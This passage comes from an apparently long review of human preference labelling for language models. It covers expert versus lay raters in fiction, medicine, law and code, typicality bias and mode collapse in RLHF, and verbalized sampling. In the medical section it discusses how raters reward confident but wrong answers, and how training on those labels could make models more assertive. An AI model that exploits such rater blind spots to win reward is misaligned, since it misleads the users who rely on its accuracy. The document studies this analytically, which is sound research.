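Short profiles appear to have an advantage partly because Kamruzzaman and colleagues plotted the best result for each number of traits. With eight traits there are 28 possible pairs and 56 possible trios but only one complete set, so short profiles had many more chances to do well by luck. The full set did significantly worse in several tests, though, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also measured agreement across all raters together. A gain on that measure could come mostly from the largest groups while smaller ones lose, as Occhipinti and colleagues found.

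Models do better when they estimate a group's average, because differences between its members then matter less. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models and people what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the answers with direct ratings from at least 50 members of each group. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one person's guess, even when the person belonged to the group. For women's judgements, the model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own toxicity ratings.

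The average of a few people's answers is a low bar for a model to beat. If a share p of a group would call a comment toxic, the average of k members' answers has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/k). With four people, the error is 25 percentage points if the group is evenly divided and 15 if it is split 90/10. A model can beat this just by giving sensible, consistent answers. Asking more people reduces the error, but asking the same model again barely helps because it tends to repeat the same mistake. A model's estimate may well be the better choice for a project that can afford only a few raters per item, but 50 raters from the group would be considerably more accurate.

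The advantage also shrinks for the groups that are hardest to recruit. When Amin and colleagues tested a model on DICES, its errors grew as they combined more demographic traits and were generally larger for less common ethnic groups. People also predicted better than most models which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Letting a model reason at length before answering sometimes made its estimates worse. After reading its reasoning, the researchers suggested that it had started to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say.

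## Differences between experts and lay raters

Age, gender and ethnicity predict individual ratings poorly, but training in a subject can reverse which output a group prefers on average. The best evidence comes from creative writing, where trained and untrained readers have judged the same pairs of texts.

### The same prose, two groups of readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared literary passages written by people and by language models. The human writers were 28 people, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Each passage imitated one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood, in at most 450 words. Writers and models received the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what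 the passage should contain. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers from the United States and Britain then judged pairs of one human and one AI passage. The writers never judged their own work, and none of the judges knew which passage came from a model. In separate tasks, they chose the better-written passage and the one closer to the original author's style.

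In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They paired each model's passage with three human-written ones.

With ordinary prompting, the odds ratios for quality were 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers, where a value below 1 favours the human passage. These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were, because each divides the odds of picking the AI passage by the odds of picking the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. For example, the paper gives a ratio of 1.87 alongside a 58% chance of choosing the AI passage, but odds of 58 to 42 are about 1.4. Converted in the same way, 0.13 means that trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, a preference for the human passage of a little under three to one.

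| Readers and question | Chose AI, ordinary prompting | Chose AI, after training on the author's books | Agreement (kappa), ordinary prompting | Agreement (kappa), after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, quality | 27% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Trained readers, style | 29% | 74% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.26 |

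In the first condition, a reward model fitted to the trained readers' choices would score the AI passages about 1.0 lower than the human ones. A model fitted to the general readers' choices would score the AI passages about 0.3 higher.

After the extra training, the trained readers largely agreed on the winner of each pair. Their kappa of 0.67 means that two of them picked the same passage about 84% of the time, so their overall split of 58 to 42 in favour of the AI passages doesn't indicate indifference. Two general readers picked the same passage about 63% of the time, barely more than their shared lean towards AI would produce by itself. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this low agreement because general readers' tastes vary, but some of the disagreement could also be carelessness.

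### What the trained readers objected to

The reversal suggests that trained readers weren't responding to a quality unique to human writing. With ordinary prompting, they tended to reject the passages that an AI-text detector rated most obviously machine-written, while general readers hardly penalised these. The detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but 3% of those from the specialised models. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between the detector's score and the trained readers' choices, and three stylistic features together for about 25%, so most of what put these readers off is still unidentified.

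Trained readers may mark down AI writing because they dislike the usual chatbot style, or because they use that style to recognise AI writing and object to a machine having written it. Removing the style would change their choices in either case. If the second explanation is right, some of the apparent expertise in their preference labels is prejudice. An experiment that showed trained readers and lay raters both true and false labels of authorship could distinguish the two explanations.

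The human passages were also at some disadvantage in the second condition, because the researchers used GPT-4o to correct grammar and inconsistencies in the specialised models' passages and regenerated any that left out required content. There were only 30 AI passages, each appearing in three pairs. The trained readers had written the human passages, so their verdicts may also reflect a preference for the kind of prose that writing programmes teach.

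*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports similar results, but it isn't an independent replication. Both papers have 28 expert judges, 50 authors, and 150 pairs in the first condition and 90 in the second. They also give the same ethics approval number and the same agreement figures for experts. The later paper has only 131 lay judges, and it is unclear whether they are among the 516 in the earlier one.

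The main results differ mainly because the later paper counts majority votes. It reports that experts preferred the human-written passage in 82.7% of pairs by majority vote, compared with about 73% of individual judgements. If three readers each independently have a 73% chance of choosing the human-written passage, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

Majority voting also helps explain why the gap between experts and lay judges seems to vanish in the later paper. After the extra training, experts preferred the AI passage in 62% of pairs and lay judges in 69%. That difference wasn't significant, but with 90 votes per group, its margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The gap narrowed but probably didn't close, since the larger analysis put it at 12 points, down from about 31, and found strong evidence that it was real.

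### The reasons each group gave

The later paper mainly adds an analysis of the short explanations judges wrote for their choices. Lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed well, were organised and were easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or powerful without saying why. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences.

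Experts wrote more than lay raters, averaging 126 words compared with 79, and quoted the text more often. They discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and whether an image served the passage, and they criticised overexplaining. In one pair of passages, an expert praised a narrator's voice as idiosyncratic and heavily influenced by the internet. A lay rater found the same passage hard to grasp, had to reread it, and preferred the other one for its simple language.

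Pay may explain part of the difference in detail. Experts earned $75 for ten judgements of quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. Raters' stated reasons may also differ from their actual ones. In a later interview, one expert admitted to looking "primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

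Earlier studies had reached contradictory conclusions about whether AI writes as well as people do. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that the studies disagreed largely because their readers valued different things. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. In the four for which they report how often readers preferred AI texts, the rate ranged from 58% to 2%:

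| Dataset | Readers | Human texts | AI texts | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | 68 business students | Film synopses from public databases | One small model trained for the task | 57.6% |
| Confederacy | 10 creative-writing students | 5 stories | 60 stories from 12 models | 23.0% |
| Pron vs Prompt | 6 literary experts | Synopses by the writer Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| TTCW | 7 critics and writers | *New Yorker* stories | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude | 2.2% |

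The researchers measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, readability, range of topics and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher. They recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions, then sorted the readers into two clusters using only these contributions, not the readers' expertise.

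Most lay readers fell into one cluster and most experts into the other, with the writing students divided between them. Readers in the lay cluster gave the most weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, and tended to favour texts with elaborate sentences but easy words. Readers in the expert cluster gave more weight to variety in topic, rhythm and emotion, and the texts they favoured were less cheerful. This fits the reasons Chakrabarty and Dhillon's judges gave, except that some of their lay judges disliked long sentences.

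Readers' tastes probably explain only part of the conflict between studies. The business students compared a small model with ordinary synopses of about 80 words, while the critics compared chatbots with stories from *The New Yorker*. Anyone might find the second comparison easier. The Confederacy rate averages 12 models, many of them weak, and GPT-4 outscored the human writers in that dataset on most criteria.

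The clusters could also partly reflect which stories each group read. If all the stories in a dataset are equally readable, readability can't help predict anyone's choices there, even if readers value it. Readers of one dataset might resemble one another because they saw the same stories. The two lay groups did cluster together despite reading different material, which is some evidence against this explanation. Marco and colleagues also report negative averages for vocabulary diversity, which are impossible under their formula, so the finding that lay readers reward varied vocabulary is unreliable.

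Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided the larger problem by giving experts and lay raters the same pairs of outputs. Their study shows that expertise can change which output raters prefer, and the five older datasets suggest how it does so.

### When a rater cannot check the answer

A lay reader's preference in literature at least shows what some readers enjoy, but a preference for a wrong answer to a medical question is much less useful. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI voices in self-diagnosis, notes that laypeople have little independent basis for checking medical advice, so they depend more on what a system suggests.

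Lay raters can see how long an answer is, how confident it sounds and how neatly it is laid out. These cues are easy to use and aren't always misleading, since a careful answer is often clear and thorough. In interviews for *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people said that clear explanations and an objective tone increased their trust in AI health answers, but a wrong answer can have both.

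Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. One reply is correct but hedged, and the other is confident and wrong. One in five raters can check the facts, and 95% of these raters pick the correct reply. The rest can't, and 65% of them pick the confident reply. The correct reply gets 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 35%, or 47% of the votes, so a reward model trained on these votes would learn to score it slightly lower than the wrong one.

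In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of confidence using an earlier generation of models. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
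|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the authoritative answers as the most accurate, though they were probably the least accurate. However, the percentages come from small samples and seem to correspond to 6 to 14 faulty answers per style. The rates at which crowdworkers found errors may also be too low, because the method used the majority view of about four raters, so an error that only one of them spotted would not be counted.

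Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers, who weren't specialists in the topics either. The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay of £0.60 per pair, with median earnings above £13 an hour, implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error. With more time and care, the same crowdworkers might have closed much of the gap.

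Overall impressions can also influence judgements of accuracy. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers correctly called it irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Across all answers, perceived assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68. Raters also liked longer answers, until the answers became repetitive.

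Training on such labels could plausibly make a model more assertive. Hosking and colleagues' only evidence for this was that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's models at the same level of rated quality. The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers rightly called this evidence preliminary.

### Medicine, law and code

Recent medical studies comparing specialists with laypeople are small. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 medical questions posted on Reddit. Five physicians rated the answers on criteria such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm. Their ratings differed clearly between the models, and ChatGPT scored best on most measures. Ten laypeople rated how understandable, useful and trustworthy the answers were, and scored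 all three models about equally well.

The study would be better evidence that laypeople miss medical differences if physicians and laypeople had answered the same rating questions, because models can differ in accuracy and still be equally easy to understand. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate. With five physician ratings, three lay ratings and three models, there were 45 possible correlations, so about two could look significant by chance.

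Experts can also misjudge what suits a patient. It is reasonable to think that clinicians undervalue simple answers, but *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) provides little evidence of this. Non-medical raters gave simplified answers about diabetes 4.78 out of 5 for ease of understanding, while medical raters gave them 3.50. However, the average over all 49 ratings was 4.76, so almost none of them could have come from medical raters.

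Lay raters don't all judge medical advice alike. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a study in urban India in which more educated participants preferred a chatbot called Verity, while less educated participants preferred one called Max. The difference was fairly large, at 0.78 standard deviations. Some participants found Verity too passive because they expected a consultation to end in treatment and didn't count rest as treatment. General education isn't medical training, but a company that recruited only graduates as raters would have missed how unacceptable Verity's cautious advice was to many of its likely users.

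In law, the evidence on who can check an answer is indirect. For *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other undergraduates read real civil cases and then wrote requests for legal advice from memory. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important, and the others 68.1%. Someone who doesn't know that a detail matters probably also won't notice when a reply ignores it, although the study didn't test this.

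On some legal questions, lay opinion is the standard. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would think or do, and *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) examines whether language models can estimate this. One test used questions about consent to contract terms that earlier researchers had asked both laypeople and legal professionals. Most of the eight models gave answers closer to those of the laypeople. Feedback from lawyers could make a model worse at predicting how ordinary people understand a contract.

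Programmers can check code more objectively by running it, but working programs still differ in style. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected preferences from 73 experts on about 3,000 pairs of Python snippets that differed in complexity, commenting, modularity or readability. The study had no lay group, so it can't show how experts and beginners differ. It does show why an expert's label on code may reflect personal preference rather than correctness. For example, a senior engineer may dislike the detailed comments that a beginner needs.

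### How far to trust agreement among experts

Experts often agree with one another more than lay raters do, even on matters of tone. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), both groups rated emotional-support replies on three qualities. Agreement between experts was 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse", while agreement between lay raters was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. The study used different but closely related statistics for the two groups.

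Averaging over more people can make lay ratings stable. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, about 11 lay raters would together give a Soothe score as reproducible as one expert's. Their average would still measure lay opinion, which may differ from the experts' view. In the study, average lay and expert scores agreed only moderately, at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, though some of the remaining gap may be noise.

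Adding more raters doesn't remove a bias they share. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy. Their median agreement with experts was 0.33. For the condolence messages, a large lay pool might consistently rate both replies as very empathetic, while a trained counsellor would notice that one of them cuts off the colleague's grief.

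Experts may agree because they learned the same rules, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who describes how the motto of American writing programmes changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. Readers trained in different decades might agree equally well among themselves but prefer different texts. Even within a profession, agreement varies with the question, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study disagreement among experts instead of removing it from the data.

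Experts are also scarce and expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained readers $7.50 per judgement of quality. The same money would buy six judgements from general readers if they earned $15 an hour and took five minutes on each. With only 28 trained readers, the 95% interval for the share choosing the prompted AI passage ran from about 20% to 35%. The estimate was precise enough to show a difference from general readers, but not to compare groups of experts with one another.

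For a model that serves the public, the case for expert raters is strongest where a reply can be wrong in ways users won't notice. The case for them is weaker for literary style, because general readers buy most books and their enjoyment counts even if critics disagree. Coyne's proposal to give each kind of question its own pool of raters suits medical replies well, since physicians could judge accuracy and patients could judge clarity, much as in Afolabi and colleagues' study. The developer would then have to decide how much clarity to give up for completeness, which neither group's labels can determine.

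## Why raters may favour typical text

General readers in the fiction studies often praised passages for being easy to follow, while trained readers complained about clichés. If most raters lean towards familiar writing, their labels could make a model more conventional even if the raters don't dislike the alternatives. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this preference for the familiar is a pervasive cause of mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving a few common answers. In one of their examples, a model wrote three short stories from the opening "Without a goodbye", and in all three a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold.

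### The hypothesis

Older psychology research found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure (the mere-exposure effect). It also found that easy-to-process text seems truer and better written, and that people scrutinise information less when it fits their expectations. These findings make it plausible that raters prefer familiar replies, but they don't measure how strong that preference is in preference labels.

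Zhang, Yu and colleagues call the proposed tendency typicality bias and write it into the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good reply y really is as an answer to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability a base model gives that reply. This probability indicates how typical the reply is, because the base model has learned from a huge body of text which words usually follow which. The weight α sets how much raters reward typicality. When α is positive, they prefer the more typical of two equally good replies. The noise term ε(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two replies to the same prompt.

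### The test on HelpSteer

To estimate α, researchers need replies of equal quality that differ in typicality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, an earlier dataset from NVIDIA (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). About 200 raters in the United States scored its 37,120 replies from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each reply on its own.

From these scores, Zhang, Yu and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal scores for correctness. Within these pairs, the reply with the higher average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) tended to score higher for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 (±0.07) with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 (±0.07) with GLM 4.5. When one reply was a standard deviation more typical than the other, it scored higher for helpfulness about 59% of the time,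 compared with 50% if typicality made no difference. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

These results are good evidence that helpfulness scores rise with predictability, beyond what correctness explains. They are much weaker evidence of a bias, because two equally correct replies can still differ in quality. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, defined as consistency and clarity of expression, and these scores had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues used a base model's perplexity to measure coherence in their evaluation. Perplexity is calculated from the average log-probability per token, which the other paper uses to measure conventionality. A fairer test would also match the pairs on coherence and verbosity, using the scores already in the dataset.

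Improbable text from a language model is also sometimes broken. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to make pairs of short stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They either raised the randomness of the model's word choices or picked the more and less predictable stories from an ordinary batch. In a blind reading of eight pairs, three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5, compared with one of the more predictable ones. In one story, a map shows a river that hasn't existed for centuries, but later the river is missing from the same map. The two researchers were the only readers and had chosen half of the pairs as extreme cases, so the counts are only suggestive. NVIDIA sampled HelpSteer's replies more conservatively, which probably prevented some failures of this kind. But if raters marked down an improbable reply because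 it contradicted itself, this would count as typicality bias in the test.

Whether a preference for typical text is a fault also depends on the task. Conventional wording makes a summary of a contract easier to follow, but it is less of a virtue in a joke. Many HelpSteer prompts ask the model to summarise, rewrite, classify or extract information from a given text. The estimate of α therefore comes largely from tasks with little room for originality, although it matters most to the argument for stories and jokes.

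A base model's probabilities are only a rough guide to what people find familiar. A model trained on millions of legal documents will assign a high probability to a standard indemnity clause, even though most raters would find it unfamiliar. Familiarity also varies between raters, because they have read different things. Two base models gave similar results, which suggests that the finding doesn't depend on the quirks of one of them, but the probabilities from both may differ from human familiarity in the same way.

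Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four more datasets, using five base models and 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred reply was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. They couldn't match these pairs on correctness, because most of the datasets have no separate correctness score. Base models may give good answers higher probability because they have learned what good answers look like, and the rate was generally higher for larger models, which tend to have learned more. One of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, has labels from GPT-4, so it provides no direct evidence about human raters.

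### How a slight preference could become a repeated answer

If raters do reward typicality, the mathematics of RLHF shows how training can magnify it. As before, the best possible model is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where β is the weight on staying close to the base model. Substituting the reward with its typicality term turns the exponential into a product of three factors:

exp(r_true/β) · exp(α log π_ref/β) · exp(ε/β)

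The middle factor equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the π_ref already in front gives π_ref raised to the power 1 + α/β. The last factor is the same for every reply to the prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The result is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Equally good replies have the same exp(r_true/β), so their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref^γ. If α is zero, γ is 1 and training preserves the base model's proportions among those replies. If α is positive, the common replies among them become more common and the rare ones rarer.

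Suppose a base model has three equally good jokes about coffee, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When α equals β, γ is 2, so we square the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divide each by their sum, 0.46. The table also gives the result at γ = 5, where α is four times β.

| Joke | Base model | After training, γ = 2 | After training, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
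| Second | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Rarest | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

A user who asked for ten jokes, one at a time, would hear the rarest about once from the base model. At γ = 5 they would probably never hear it, although raters think it is as good as the others.

The bias matters most when answers are about equally good, and much less when one is clearly better. Suppose a base model names Sydney as Australia's capital 70% of the time and Canberra 30%, and raters' true preference for Canberra adds 5 points of reward. With β = 1 and no typicality bias, the trained model would answer Canberra 98% of the time, and with γ = 2 it would still do so 96% of the time. The bias should therefore have little effect on questions with a single right answer, and should most affect stories, jokes, names and advice, which have many good answers.

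Typicality bias can also look like a real preference in the labels. The base model in the condolence example writes the secular message four times as often as the religious one. If raters consider the two messages equally good but have an α of 0.6, the secular one gets a bonus of 0.6 × ln 4, or 0.83. That bonus alone would produce the 70/30 split, even if no rater objected to religion.

The measured α can't be used directly in these calculations, however. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply, which is the sum over its tokens. For a reply of n tokens, their estimate implies γ = 1 + α/(nβ). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7 for a one-token answer and about 1.06 for a 100-token reply, roughly the average length in HelpSteer. The condolence messages have about 20 tokens each, so the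 secular one's bonus would be about 0.04, and the split would be 51/49.

The bias could still matter in long replies, because their probabilities under the base model can differ by many orders of magnitude. Two HelpSteer replies one standard deviation apart in typicality would differ by about 0.35 in reward. With β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the more typical reply over the other by about 33. So the measured bias is large enough to push a model towards typical prose, but it supports the extreme sharpening in the table only for very short answers, such as the name of a US state.

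The simple exponent also requires the model that measures typicality to be the one that training stays close to. Training usually stays close to a fine-tuned model, while raters' sense of what is familiar comes from elsewhere. If the two differ, training would still favour typical text, but the formula would no longer reduce to a single power of one model's probabilities.

### Asking for a distribution

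Zhang, Yu and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no retraining, which they call verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is the most typical joke when the user asks for one, but a varied set when the user asks for several with probabilities. That set may resemble what the base model would produce.

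On poems, stories and jokes, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests. The researchers measured diversity as the average dissimilarity between numerical representations of the texts' meaning. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones. In a separate test, direct requests for US states kept producing California and Texas, while the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the 50 states closely matched how often each appears in a large public collection of training text.

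People also noticed the difference. The researchers recruited 30 raters per task to score pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One output per request | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list produced almost all of the improvement, presumably because a model avoids repeating a joke it has already written in the same reply. Adding probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared lists with and without probabilities on simple questions with many possible answers and found little benefit from the probabilities. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with a plain list and 87% with probabilities, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered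 92% and 94%.

Asking a model for an improbable output may not work if the model is small or is asked for only one output. Nik Khah and Bahreini told Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write a story that it would produce with less than 10% probability. The result was less predictable than an ordinary story in only 11 of 29 pairs. They suggest that the model wrote melodrama, with apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may be very predictable to a base model.

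Verbalized sampling shows that a trained model can still produce much of the variety it seems to have lost. This is useful for getting varied outputs, but it is weak evidence about why the variety disappeared. The explanation for why the method works assumes a model that has already collapsed, and it would hold equally well if example answers or the training objective had caused the collapse. The method may also work simply because describing a distribution is easier for a language model than drawing from one. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models' answers with people's, found that most general-purpose models describe the spread of human responses more accurately than they reproduce it when sampled repeatedly.

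Researchers could get better evidence about the cause by training one model on ordinary preference labels and another on labels corrected for typicality, then comparing how varied their outputs are. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the reverse of this experiment. It used DPO, but the preferred reply in each training pair was the rarest of the good ones, and the rejected reply was the most common of the poor ones. When asked to invent people, the resulting model produced up to 45.6% more varied names, birthplaces and jobs than a model trained with ordinary DPO. This suggests that rewarding typical answers would make a model's output less varied.

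### Causes that don't depend on raters' taste

Reward models can favour typical text even if raters do not, because developers build them from language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to such words. The difference was surprisingly durable when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

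The study shows that a base model's biases can persist in a reward model's scores. A developer whose reward model favoured conventional replies therefore couldn't assume that the raters had caused this, or that hiring different raters would remove it. The study used one-word answers, which are very different from stories, and it doesn't show that reward models favour typical text in general.

The training objective can also narrow output by itself. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that if training only maximises reward, giving all the probability to one top-scoring answer is optimal, even when other answers score just as highly. The penalty for moving away from the base model may be too weak to prevent this. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that small differences in reward become exponential differences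 in probability. With a penalty weight of β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so a trivial preference or an error in the reward model is enough to eliminate an answer.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that training narrowed a model's output on a task that did not involve raters' taste. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for random people, each with a first name, city of birth and occupation. Before DPO training, the model already used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. They then trained it to prefer any answer in the correct format to any in the wrong one. The model's choices became less varied, although the labels did not favour any name over another.

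This explanation is compatible with typicality bias. If equally good answers get exactly equal rewards and the penalty applies, the ideal result of training keeps the base model's proportions among them, as GX-Chen and colleagues also note. The exponential can only magnify a difference in rewards that already exists. Typicality bias could create that difference, and so could chance variation in which replies raters saw.

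### Variety lost before preference training

A larger difficulty for the typicality account is that much of the narrowing happens during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, before a model learns from any preference labels. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured output diversity at each stage for several versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did the same for poems by Tulu 3, a model with 70 billion parameters. The table gives the losses as percentages of the base model's diversity.

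| Model | Lost in supervised fine-tuning | Lost in DPO | Left after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 62% | 4% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 38% | 23% | 39% |
| Tulu 3 | 54% | 22% | 24% |

The two teams used different tasks and measures, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but in every case the model lost more diversity while imitating examples than in DPO. Preference labels can still reduce diversity considerably. DPO cut Tulu 3's remaining diversity by about half, from 20.8% to 10.8% on the researchers' scale.

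Human raters may not have caused even those later losses, because Olmo 3's preference pairs came from models or from GPT's judgements. Another version of Olmo 3 skipped fine-tuning and DPO and was trained only by reinforcement learning with other rewards. It kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but its stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's, while stories from the Think and Instruct versions won over 97%. Some variety is worth losing, since a base model's wider range includes bad stories and wrong answers.

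The example answers seem to matter more than the act of imitating them. The Think version learned from reasoning examples by only two other models, while the Instruct version also learned from a wider range of sources and recovered some of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, but the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. In work cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. The model could have learned this cliché by imitation, whatever its raters liked.

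Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared how often two answers to the same question match when they come from a model and when they come from people. A ratio of 2 means the model's answers match twice as often, so it effectively has half as many different answers as people do. They fine-tuned four small models on people's responses to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. On an American survey, though, the fourth model's ratio rose to 2.2 early in training before it came down.

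On programming problems, two of the same four models initially wrote more varied programs than people did, and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions brought all four closer to the human level of variety. Training on varied human answers can therefore restore variety as well as reduce it. Survey answers and short programs are simpler than stories, but the finding is evidence against the idea that training a language model inevitably makes it repetitive. If raters shared a typicality bias, collecting more of their preference labels wouldn't correct it in the same way.

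### The effect of the chat format

The format of a request can also narrow a model's output. Chat models normally receive requests in a template, with hidden markers that separate the user's message from the reply. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same requests with and without this template. Removing it increased diversity in 41 of 45 comparisons. One model's news headlines were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but also covered sport, health and politics without it. On one set of story openings, removing the template doubled Llama 3 8B's diversity score from 0.19 to 0.38.

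One of the five models had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and its stories also became more varied without the template, which preference labels can't explain. The template probably isn't an independent cause, though, because its markers were present when the model learned its habits. They may act as a cue for those habits, and removing them may make the model behave more like its base version. Yun and colleagues found that even plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" reduced variety.

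### Whether model judges prefer predictable text

Models now supply many preference labels, so their preferences matter too. If training made models both write more predictably and favour predictable writing, labels from model judges could make each new model's writing less varied than the last's. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training. Every version wrote stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

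As expected, training made the models write more predictably. We can see this in surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, calculated here with a base model from the other family. Surprisal per token was 7% to 9% lower in stories from the trained OLMo-2 versions than in those from the untrained version, and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr. In both families, almost all of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning.

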